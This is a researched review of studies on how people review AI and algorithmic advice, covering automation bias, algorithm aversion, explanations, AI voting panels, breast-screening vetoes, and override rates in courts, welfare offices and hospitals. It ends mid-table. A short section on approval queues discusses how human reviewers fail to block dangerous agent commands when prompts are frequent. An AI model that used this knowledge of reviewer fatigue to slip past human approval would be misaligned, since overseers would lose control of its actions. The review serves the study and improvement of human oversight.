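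The experiment has limits. Participants heard isolated recordings and knew little about the patients. They all encountered the failures in the same order, so tiredness may have contributed to the results. The mismatched pictures also make the results for the last ten recordings hard to interpret. Few real systems go from 90% to zero within 40 cases.

Even so, a hospital could use the doctors' first answers to detect a fault in the AI. Those answers stayed accurate while the AI got worse, so disagreements between the two must have become much more common. A program that counted disagreements could have raised an alarm about the fault, which most participants never noticed. Asking for an independent answer first may therefore be more useful as a source of data than as a way to improve the decision at hand.

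An earlier experiment with mammograms found even stronger reliance. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

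### Recruiters who trusted the AI too little

People can also lose accuracy by rejecting good advice, as the doctors did at the start. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a well-known experiment on over-reliance, also contains evidence of this. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and pick out the candidates whose mathematical ability was above a threshold, then checked their answers against the candidates' real test scores. Dell'Acqua randomly gave the recruiters no AI or one of three systems, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. Every recruiter could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

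The recruiters practised on the first 12 applications, with feedback after each. The table shows estimates for the remaining 32, adjusted for differences between recruiters.

| AI's accuracy | Recommendations followed | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72% | 20 seconds |
| 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Over 99% | 85% | 85% | 19 seconds |

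Recruiters with the 75% system spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% system, which supports Dell'Acqua's argument that a better AI makes people less attentive. The evidence that recruiters with the 75% system also made better decisions is weaker. On yes-or-no decisions, the difference was about one percentage point and could easily be chance. The difference approached statistical significance only on a ten-point scale that also measured the recruiters' confidence. That scale was one of two measures Dell'Acqua had registered in advance.

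Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, notes that recruiters whose AI was right 85% of the time could have matched its accuracy by copying it. They were right 74% of the time, so they must have overturned many more correct recommendations than wrong ones. Even recruiters who knew that their AI was right more than 99% of the time rejected about 15% of its recommendations.

Collins also doubts that a repeat of the experiment would show the same difference in accuracy. The descriptions of the two systems differed in both percentages and wording (one performed "very well", the other "well"), so it is unclear which difference the recruiters reacted to. Dell'Acqua concludes that organisations may sometimes get better results from a less accurate AI. That would not be worthwhile in this experiment, where the weaker system added ten seconds per application and made little or no difference to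 the share of right decisions.

### Biased advice, weakly followed

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human review stops discrimination. It recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants for a job or a loan, 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done.

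A third of the professionals worked alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Both systems showed how much each characteristic contributed to an applicant's grade.

The professionals followed the two systems equally often, so neither the warning nor the visible weight on gender made them more sceptical. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by following the AI every time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to accept a machine's advice even when it is good.

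The weak influence still changed who was chosen. Professionals working alone favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women and Italians. A small influence in the same direction across thousands of decisions can reverse the overall bias even if reviewers reject the advice nearly half the time. An override rate close to 50% therefore would not prove that reviewers were correcting a biased system.

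The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices about as much with either AI as without one. In follow-up interviews, 13 volunteers saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge company guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. This suggests that some reviewers let biased advice pass because they think it serves the company, a problem that better detection of bias would not fix.

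The AI's influence may be stronger in other settings. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports a University of Washington experiment in which people picked three of five candidates for interview, and their choices mirrored the bias in simulated AI advice. By contrast, Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* reports a British trial in which an AI stethoscope did not significantly raise the number of heart failure diagnoses overall, mainly because many doctors did not use it consistently.

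The same person can rely on an AI too much and too little at different times. In the heart-sound trial, participants rejected correct answers early on and accepted wrong ones later. A useful remedy therefore has to help people tell good advice from bad, not just make them more sceptical.

### Explanations

Organisations often ask an AI to explain its proposals, hoping that reviewers will spot faulty reasoning. Lane and Boussioux (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, tested this with 228 people who screened 48 entries to a competition for ideas on health equity. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 of the screeners were experts and 156 were not. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject an entry, and some saw that recommendation with a written rationale.

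Across 3,002 decisions, the rationales made people more likely to follow the AI. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes a newer version of the paper, in which recommendations improved decisions only when they came without rationales. People were especially likely to follow the AI when it gave reasons to reject an entry, so they rejected more entries that an expert panel would have advanced. The researchers conclude that people read the persuasive text instead of checking the entry themselves.

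This finding is not fully settled, because an earlier analysis of the same experiment found that both groups with AI advice outperformed the people who worked alone. "Correct" here also means agreement with a panel of experts, who may misjudge an early-stage idea.

Explanations made people in the competition follow bad advice, but employees at a large fashion company rejected more good advice when they could see how the algorithm worked. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* compares two algorithms that advised these employees on how many products to send to each shop. The algorithms performed about equally well, but people could interpret only one of them. When employees felt very uncertain, they accepted more advice from the algorithm they could not interpret, and they performed better with it.

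Other evidence is more favourable. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) reports that explanations helped experts, who can compare the AI's reasons with their own knowledge of the subject. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* suggests a way to reconcile these results. It reports that people accepted the AI's answer in a reading test where checking its explanation was as hard as doing the task, but that they are more likely to engage with an explanation that is simpler than the task.

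In Lijo's terms, a good explanation, such as a link to a figure's source, reduces the time it takes to find a fault. A paragraph arguing that a business idea lacks originality gives reviewers nothing they can check quickly, and may only make the recommendation sound better.

Showing reviewers an AI's past performance may help them more than showing them the AI's reasons. In *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026), 272 participants saw information about an AI's performance in one of five forms. Seeing how the AI had done on similar earlier cases improved their decisions, especially when the AI was confident but wrong, while seeing its overall accuracy did not. Participants did not report understanding the system any better.

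This may help explain the heart-sound result. Participants knew that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but not how accurate it had been on recordings like the one they were hearing. To show reviewers the AI's accuracy on similar past cases, an organisation needs trustworthy labels for those cases, such as labels from blind re-review.

### Feedback, training and incentives

The best evidence for feedback comes from visual search experiments. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) gave people short bursts of searching in which targets were common and feedback was immediate. The searchers' miss rates then stayed lower during longer periods when targets were rare and feedback was poor. Seeded test cases could serve the same purpose in an approval queue if reviewers learn about each miss immediately.

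The experiments with AI advice do not isolate the effect of feedback. Dell'Acqua's recruiters all received feedback on the first 12 applications, so there was no comparison group without it. Even after this practice, those with the 85% system accepted too few of its recommendations. The professionals interviewed by the Joint Research Centre complained that, without feedback, they could not judge their own performance or the AI's.

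General training about AI does not seem to be enough to prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which doctors diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the doctors, three of the six suggestions contained deliberate errors. According to Patel's summary in a newsletter, 44 doctors took part, and they showed automation bias despite 20 hours of training on how such models work and fail. Because every doctor had received the training, the trial cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

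Paying reviewers for good results has a mixed record. Dell'Acqua's recruiters and the Joint Research Centre's professionals earned more for better choices, but both groups rejected advice that would have made them money. The targeted bonus that Holstein and colleagues tested worked better, probably because it directed effort to the cases where the AI was unsure.

Incentives can also discourage reviewers from asking for an AI's reasons. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which people acted as lending officers and reviewed real requests for $10,000 loans. They could ask why the AI had rated one borrower as riskier than another, which might have revealed that race or gender had played a part. They were most likely to skip the explanation when their bonus depended on repayment. A company that wants reviewers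 to catch discrimination will therefore need to reward them for catching it, because a bonus for profitable loans gives them a reason to avoid the explanation.

### Fewer prompts

If people stop reading after dozens of prompts, showing them fewer should help. None of these experiments varied only the number of prompts, but Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of the possible gain. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and 13.6% of all 1,053. At the early rate, they would have blocked about 36 more commands and still approved more than 870.

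The gain could be larger, because removing safe prompts also makes dangerous ones more common among the rest. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, and a rule automatically approves 90% of the safe ones. About one in 100 of the remaining prompts is then dangerous. If blocking a safe prompt is as bad as approving a dangerous one, the evidence ratio that justifies a block falls from about 1,000 to about 100. Reviewers would then have fewer prompts to read and should block more readily.

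The benefit depends on which commands the rule removes from review. If it also approves 90% of the dangerous commands, no person sees those, and dangerous commands are as rare as before among the remaining prompts. An organisation can test for this by passing seeded dangerous commands through the rule as well as showing them to reviewers.

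## Experiments and screening trials with several opinions

When several AI systems judge the same case, a reviewer may see both what they recommend and how many of them agree. In an online experiment with 348 participants, Tsuchiya and Baba (*More Isn't Always Better*, 2026) tested how this affects people's decisions.

### Panels of one, three and five AIs

Each participant judged 50 cases of one kind: whether an American in about 1994 earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again. Participants first gave their own answer, then read advice from one, three or five AIs in turn and gave a final answer. Each AI was a simple statistical model that got exactly 35 of the 50 cases right, and GPT-4o wrote out the model's reasons. The models got different cases wrong, so they sometimes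 disagreed.

People were right 64% of the time before any advice. On the income task, their final accuracy averaged 70.6% with one AI and 73.7% with three. On the dating task, the median rose from 64% to 68%. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on either task, and the number of AIs made no significant difference to accuracy on the reoffending task. Giving three AIs human faces, names and a chatty tone did not change accuracy or reliance.

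The split of votes had a much larger effect than the number of AIs. The table shows how often people who had disagreed with the AI majority switched to its answer.

| AI votes | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 0 | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| 2 to 1 | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| 5 to 0 | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| 4 to 1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 3 to 2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

Following a unanimous panel was usually sensible, because the AIs were more accurate when they all agreed. But people also followed unanimous panels that were wrong. On the income task, people who started with the right answer kept it only 21% of the time when all three AIs opposed them, compared with 60% when one AI dissented.

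A dissenting AI also made people less willing to accept a correction. On the same task, people who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one 90% of the time when all three AIs agreed on it, but 46% of the time when only two of the three did. A single dissent made people more independent, but not clearly better at telling good advice from bad. With five AIs, people's final answers were more accurate than their first ones when the vote was 4 to 1, but the advice did not significantly improve accuracy on any task when the vote was 3 to 2.

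If the models erred independently and both answers were equally likely beforehand, only the size of the majority's lead would matter. A vote of 3 to 0 or 4 to 1 would make the majority 93% likely to be right, and 2 to 1 or 3 to 2 would make it 70% likely. But people switched less often at 4 to 1 than at 3 to 0, and less often at 3 to 2 than at 2 to 1. Some of this caution was probably justified, because the models had learned from the same 500 cases, and when errors overlap, a vote of 4 to 1 is weaker evidence than a vote of 3 to 0.

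Tsuchiya and Baba did not assign the disagreements at random. The models disagreed on cases where their data supported both answers, and these cases were probably harder for people too. Some of the apparent effect of dissent may therefore be due to difficulty.

### Whether people treat agreement as evidence

Psychologists distinguish informational influence, where people follow a group because they think it is probably right, from normative influence, where they follow it to fit in. A reviewer who treats agreement among AIs as evidence may change their mind on learning that the AIs share blind spots, but learning this would not remove social pressure to agree.

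In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2025) asked just over 90 people to discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. The agents supported the participant's view on one topic and opposed it on the other. The arguments were the same however many agents presented them.

Participants who disagreed with three agents moved about half a point towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while those who disagreed with one agent moved slightly away from its view. Five agents did not shift opinions significantly more than one. Participants who talked to several agents reported more pressure to conform, and one compared the experience to "mean girls but with AI", but they did not report significantly more informational influence. Song and colleagues conclude that people see agreement among AIs as repetition, perhaps because they assume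 all the agents draw on the same system or data.

Tsuchiya and Baba disagree, citing their own results as a counterexample. Some of their participants wrote that they had followed the majority because it seemed more likely to be correct. In three of the nine groups that saw several AIs, people who thought the AIs more intelligent than themselves switched more often. This pattern is suggestive but inconsistent. Of the 24 correlations they tested between switching and either perceived intelligence or perceived pressure, five were significant, when chance alone would produce about one.

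Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, offer a possible explanation for the disagreement. They had 127 people discuss one factual claim and one question of values with three GPT-4o agents over four rounds. Participants met one of three patterns:

- **Majority:** all three agents opposed the participant throughout.
- **Minority:** one agent opposed the participant and two gave support.
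- **Shifting majority:** one agent opposed the participant at first, a second joined it in the third round and the last in the fourth.

On the factual claim, a united majority changed opinions fastest and furthest, by 0.7 to 1.1 standard deviations more than the shifting majority did. It also raised people's confidence quickly, while the shifting majority raised it later. By the end, participants who had faced the shifting majority were more confident than those who had faced a lone opponent. On the question of values, the differences were smaller and less consistent. People may therefore treat agreement as evidence more when a question has a right answer, as in Tsuchiya and Baba's tasks, than when it is a matter of opinion, as in Song and colleagues' discussions.

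Song and colleagues' design also made informational influence harder to detect, because the extra agents added no extra arguments. In Lee and Lee's study, three opposing agents probably made more arguments than one, so the results do not isolate the effect of agreement. Lee and Lee also measured changes of opinion rather than accuracy.

Most proposals in an approval queue are more like the factual tasks, so reviewers will probably treat agreement among checkers as evidence. This is reasonable up to a point, but they may overestimate the strength of that evidence, since Kohli's nine models provided only about as much evidence as two independent votes.

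### When people can dismiss a machine's flag

In breast screening, people sometimes give a machine's opinion less weight than a colleague's. In many European programmes, two readers examine each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. If either flags something suspicious, the case may go to a consensus discussion to decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. That discussion can veto the flag, and a veto is false if the woman has cancer.

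ScreenTrustCAD, a trial in Stockholm, added an AI as a third independent reader of mammograms. A flag from any of the three readers sent the mammogram for discussion. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues) reports what happened to 5,489 mammograms flagged among 54,991 women.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Mammograms | Women recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 100 recalls |
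|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22 |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3 |
| Two radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 3 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34 |

After discussion, women flagged by a single radiologist were recalled three times as often as women flagged only by the AI, yet recalls of women flagged only by the AI were more than six times as likely to reveal cancer. Agreement between radiologists was also persuasive. When two radiologists flagged a mammogram and the AI did not, 57% of the women were recalled after discussion, but only one recall in 40 revealed cancer.

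This suggests, but does not prove, that the radiologists demanded stronger evidence before acting on an AI flag. If most AI flags were plainly harmless and a few plainly cancer, while most of the radiologists' flags were borderline, a panel that applied the same standard to both would also recall fewer of the AI's flags and find more cancer per recall. Dembrower and colleagues also acknowledge, in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, that the signs the AI detected may have been harder for people to see.

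Evidence is missing on the 1,800 women whom only the AI flagged and who were not recalled after the discussion. If 1% of them had cancer, 18 cancers were missed, about as many as were found among the women whom only the AI flagged and who were recalled. Dembrower and colleagues planned to look for missed cancers later by counting interval cancers, which cause symptoms between screenings.

Even with these dismissals, the AI was useful. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports as the trial's main result that one radiologist and the AI found 261 cancers, while two radiologists found 250.

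### The same veto in other programmes

We can compare how strictly people filtered AI flags in later studies. de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, studied a service in north-east Scotland where readers saw the AI's opinion only if it recommended a recall after the normal process had ended without one. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, added an AI to double reading in Germany. The German figures below are differences between results with and without the AI.

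| Programme | Flags from the AI only | Women recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 100 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 1.0 |
| Scotland | 1,345 | 55 (4.1%) | 11 | 0.8 |
| Germany | 861 | 149 (17.3%) | 10 | 1.2 |

Of the women whom only the AI had flagged, the German panel recalled about four times as large a share as the Stockholm panel, but it found only slightly more cancers per flag. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* describes an earlier project whose reviewers were even stricter than Stockholm's. They recalled 70 women after 2,606 AI flags and found 24 cancers, or 0.9 per 100 flags. If the flags were similar, the Stockholm panel would have found few extra cancers by recalling more women. But the programmes used different AI systems and thresholds, and the cancer counts are small.

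The Scottish reviewers spent 30 seconds or less on 63% of the flags and recalled only 7 of those 848 women, 3 of whom had cancer. A fast dismissal may mean that the flag was obviously harmless or that the reviewer hardly looked. The reviewers' reasons are more informative. They cited no notable change from earlier mammograms in 54% of dismissals, and in another 30% they judged that the area the AI had marked looked benign. De Vries and colleagues do not yet have the three years of follow-up needed to show how often these reasons were wrong.

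### What long follow-up revealed

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, used old mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres and replaced the second human reader's opinion with that of a Google AI. Pairs drawn from 22 experienced readers then made the final decision on cases that needed arbitration, the British term for the consensus discussion. They repeated the exercise with the two original human opinions. Because the mammograms were old, 39 months of follow-up records were available to show who had cancer, including interval cancers and cancers found at the next screening.

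| | Human and AI | Two humans |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged before arbitration | 65.4% | 55.7% |
| Cancers recalled after arbitration | 49.2% | 48.0% |
| Healthy women flagged before arbitration | 11.8% | 8.7% |
| Healthy women recalled after arbitration | 3.2% | 3.5% |

Arbitration removed nearly all of the AI's advantage in detecting cancer. Based on these percentages, the pairs who saw the AI's opinion dismissed flags for about 117 women with cancer and about 3,860 without it. They avoided 33 false alarms for each cancer they dismissed, compared with about 42 when both opinions came from people. Whether either trade-off is worthwhile depends on the harm of an unnecessary recall and the benefit of finding a cancer earlier.

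The pairs vetoed the AI's flags on 93 women who had cancer. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, 28 were interval cancers, and the next screening found the other 52.

But recalling these 93 women would have found fewer than 93 cancers. Experts had marked the location of the cancer in 84 of them, and in 36 of those 84 the AI had marked the wrong place, so a recall might have missed the cancer. Some cancers may also have been too small to diagnose at the time. The reviewers' clearest errors are among the 24 women in whom the AI marked only the cancer.

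Earlier mammograms may have misled the pairs, since they were available for 75% of the 93 women but only 50% of all the cases that went to arbitration with an AI opinion. The Scottish reviewers' most common reason for dismissing a flag was that nothing had changed, which may therefore sometimes be a poor reason.

The pairs knew which opinion came from the AI. They saw the first reader's opinion beside the AI's output and the regions the AI had highlighted (Xi and Golden, 2026, *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*). The pairs were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the 93 cases, but the study cannot show whether they would have trusted the same marks from a colleague.

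Using the AI as a reader halved the number of ordinary readings in eligible cases but raised the number of arbitrations by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. At the centre that discussed only disagreements, arbitrations more than doubled. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would still fall by 40%. However, arbitration could become the bottleneck in a service with few senior readers.

### Showing votes, dissent and flags to a reviewer

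Asking for a person's view before showing them the AIs' votes is useful only if a disagreement leads to some further step. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants all answered first, and most still gave up correct answers when three AIs opposed them on the income task. In Stockholm, a flag from any reader led to a discussion, so a radiologist's first opinion could not be lost in this way. An approval pipeline could copy this by sending a case to a second person whenever the reviewer's first answer conflicts with the AI consensus, even if the reviewer then changes their mind.

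None of these experiments compared showing the vote count with hiding it. Hiding it permanently would waste information, since unanimous panels were more accurate than divided ones. But the count alone can suggest too much certainty when the models make some of the same errors. A better display would wait until the reviewer has given a first answer, then show how often panels with the same vote were right in past cases.

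If one checker disagrees with the others, the reviewer should see its reasons. Tsuchiya and Baba suggest highlighting minority views and presenting the AIs' reasons so that they are easy to compare. This seems most useful when the vote is 3 to 2, where participants gained nothing from the advice and became less confident on two of the three tasks. For these votes, the interface could present the case for each side without naming a winner.

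When AIs discuss a case before reporting, the discussion can hide their original disagreement. In Lee and Lee's study, a shifting majority made people more confident by the end, although an agent can change its vote without new evidence. Lee and Lee propose showing whether agents share sources and requiring outside evidence before an agent changes its position. The log should also keep each checker's vote from before the discussion, so that a reviewer can distinguish three independent approvals from one approval that two others copied.

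The screening results also raise the question of whether reviewers should know that a flag came from a machine. Resistance to AI may fade with exposure. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people who repeatedly described abstract shapes with human and AI partners at first avoided wording they thought came from an AI, then gradually adopted it as it became the group's norm. A screening service could measure the label's effect by hiding the source of a random half of its flags, then comparing how often reviewers dismiss flags from each half after discussion and how many women with dismissed flags later develop cancer.

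## Override records from public services and medicine

Courts, welfare offices and hospitals seldom run trials like these, but many keep records of how often staff override a machine, who does it and in which cases. The records do not show how much the machine influenced the decisions that match its advice, because staff would often have made the same decision without it.

In a field experiment at a selective US college, reported in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts* (2026), admissions officers reviewed 19,545 applications, each with a score from one of two prediction models, chosen at random. The models were about equally accurate but could score the same applicant differently. The officers' decisions were largely the same with either score. If they had been rubber-stamping, applicants assigned the more favourable score would have had a better chance of admission. However,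 the officers may have ignored the scores altogether, and the consistency of their decisions doesn't show that the decisions were good.

### Similar override rates, different results

To find out whether overrides improve decisions, researchers have to link them to outcomes. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) does this for bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The judges decide which defendants to release before trial, and an algorithm gives them a risk score and a recommendation for each defendant. A release goes wrong if the defendant misses a court date or is arrested for a new crime.

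A judge who detains more people will usually see fewer releases go wrong, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 14 of those releases go wrong. If only 12 would have gone wrong among the 80 defendants the algorithm rated safest, the judge's overrides did harm. Because of selective labels, the outcome is unknown for any of those 80 defendants whom the judge detained. Angelova and colleagues estimated the missing outcomes from other judges' results, which was possible because cases reached judges more or less at random.

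On average, the overrides raised the share of releases that went wrong by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% chose their overrides no better than chance. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, gives the number of judges as 62, so the 10% who did better than the algorithm were only about six people.

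The good judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics, so a court could not have identified them by their override rates. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the good judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. These explanations are only suggestive because there were so few good judges.

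A 2018 study by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li followed 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers could override the test by hiring people it rated below other applicants. Angelova and colleagues report that the managers who did this most made worse hires than managers with similar applicants, which suggests that their overrides were not based on good private information.

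### What else changes the rate

Override rates can change for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), judges facing re-election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions soon returned to normal, and the share of releases that went wrong hardly changed. A court that tracked only overrides might have mistaken the judges' caution for better use of the algorithm.

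A recommendation can also protect the person who follows it from blame. The economist Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright attributes this to judges facing less blame for a mistake when the algorithm recommended the decision. If so, judges may follow recommendations more to protect themselves than because they trust the score.

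A score's influence may also fade over time. Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of more than a million criminal cases in Kentucky examined a 2011 law that made risk scores a mandatory part of bail decisions. The law led to only a small rise in releases before trial, which shrank as judges returned to their old habits.

An override rate can stay nearly steady even when the tool's recommendations change. *Risk assessment as policy* examines US immigration detention, where a program advised officers on whom to hold. In June 2017 the program stopped recommending release. It then recommended detention much more often, but officers became only slightly more likely to override it. If they had been judging each case independently, they should have rejected many of the new recommendations. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who chose release, which cancelled out some of the remaining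 disagreement.

### When the score was wrong

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created a rare chance to see whether staff override a machine more often when it is wrong. In August 2016, the county's child-protection hotline began showing staff a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. Staff decide whether to send a social worker to investigate. If the program rated a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, it flagged the call, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

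The fault gave some families the wrong score, partly because the database returned zeros for facts about their history. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with staff decisions. The data covered 11,802 calls, excluding those over which staff had no discretion.

Staff investigated 66% of all flagged calls but only 57% of those the program had flagged by mistake. They therefore overrode 43% of the wrong flags and fewer than 34% of the correct ones, even though each override needed approval. They did better still when scores were too low, as the table shows for calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15.

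| Displayed score | Calls investigated | Investigations that led to services for the family |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Correct or too high | About 30% | 15% |

The last column suggests that the extra investigations were worthwhile. It covers only calls that staff investigated, so it cannot show how many families they wrongly left alone. Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except in the highest band.

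This is good evidence that human discretion limited the damage from the fault, but staff may not have realised that any score was wrong. Someone who relied mainly on the call and the family's records, giving the score little weight, would have produced much the same pattern. Staff did give the program some weight, however. They investigated 71% of the calls that deserved a flag according to the corrected scores, up from 58% before the program arrived. Over the same period, the share of investigations that led neither to services nor to a link with an existing case fell from 63% to 56%.

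The hotline staff also had two advantages. They could open the records behind the score and see the history that the program had read as zero, and they had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues say it is an open question whether people who started the job later would do as well.

### Rates close to zero

Staff elsewhere have overridden automated results far less often. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups with different access to training and other help. It applied a fixed scoring formula to the answers to 24 questions, and clerks could change the result. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports early statistics showing that clerks did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) puts the rate below 4%. The two figures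 may cover different periods.

According to AlgorithmWatch, clerks mostly lacked the time to consider cases in detail and feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. They had to write a justification only if they changed the program's result. Trust probably doesn't explain why they accepted the results, since many clerks disliked the program. In a government evaluation, 44% of job centres called it useless in their daily work.

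The program also decided fewer outcomes than the log suggests. Clerks entered the answers to 16 of the 24 questions, and some chose answers that would put a person in the group they wanted. The log then recorded that the clerk had accepted the program's result, although the clerk had in effect made the decision. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe such workarounds as one reason open corrections were so rare.

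It is also impossible to calculate how many of the accepted results were wrong, because the formula did not estimate anyone's chances of finding work, so there is no outcome to compare its results with. The ministry had tuned it to place about 60% of people in the middle group and 20% in each of the others, and later changed the target to 70% and 15%. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same program, found that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology all affected how well clerks could oversee it. Training clerks to resist automation bias would therefore have addressed only part of the problem.

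In Spain, police use a program called VioGén to assess the risk that a woman who reports domestic violence will suffer it again. An officer enters her answers to a list of questions, and the program returns a risk level that determines how much protection she gets. Officers can raise the level by hand, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*.

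Officers are often said to accept 95% of VioGén's scores. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) takes this figure from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona. Spanish officials also gave a figure of about 95% in a New York Times report, which The Star republished as *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). The rate may have barely changed in ten years, or the officials may have been repeating the old figure.

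Eticas concludes that officers have handed their judgement over to the program, but the acceptance rate alone is not enough to establish this. Eticas also cites research suggesting that officers question the program less when their workload rises, which would be an example of a bottleneck causing rubber-stamping.

About 8% of the women VioGén rated at negligible risk and 14% of those it rated at low risk reported further harm. In 55 of the 98 homicides covered by a judicial review, the program had rated the woman at negligible or low risk.

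This last figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many women receive such ratings. If 80% did, the other 20% would account for 44% of the killings, so their risk would be about three times as high. The score would then be informative even though most of the women killed had a low one. To judge the officers, an investigator would need to know how often they left a score unchanged despite evidence that it was too low. The Spanish government announced a major overhaul in January 2025 after questions about the system's effectiveness (The Star, *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism*, 2025).

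### Rates close to 100%

Doctors, by contrast, often override drug-safety alerts. When a doctor prescribes a drug that may harm the patient, hospital software displays a warning, and the doctor can cancel the order or override the alert and continue. Here the software checks the doctor's proposed decision. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) note in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* that frequent overrides have raised doubts about whether these systems protect patients.

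In an extreme example from two Saudi hospitals, *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* counted 4.4 million alerts for 5.1 million prescribed drugs. For inpatients, the software produced more than three alerts per drug. Staff overrode 95% of all alerts, and the log contains no reason for 37.7%. Among the alerts that reviewers examined, those about drug allergies were the most likely to have been wrongly overridden, a mistake that can cause a fatal reaction.

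But many overrides are correct, because the software may warn about a risk that the doctor has already considered. In two older studies, reviewers checked a sample of overrides against patients' records. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs* covers 24,849 alerts about drug interactions in US primary care between 2009 and 2011. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers 4,120 alerts about drugs that can be unsafe for people with poor kidney function. The last column of the table is a rough estimate of the share of alerts that were inappropriately overridden, calculated by multiplying the override rate by the share of sampled overrides that were inappropriate.

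| Type of alert | Override rate | Appropriate overrides | Alerts wrongly overridden |
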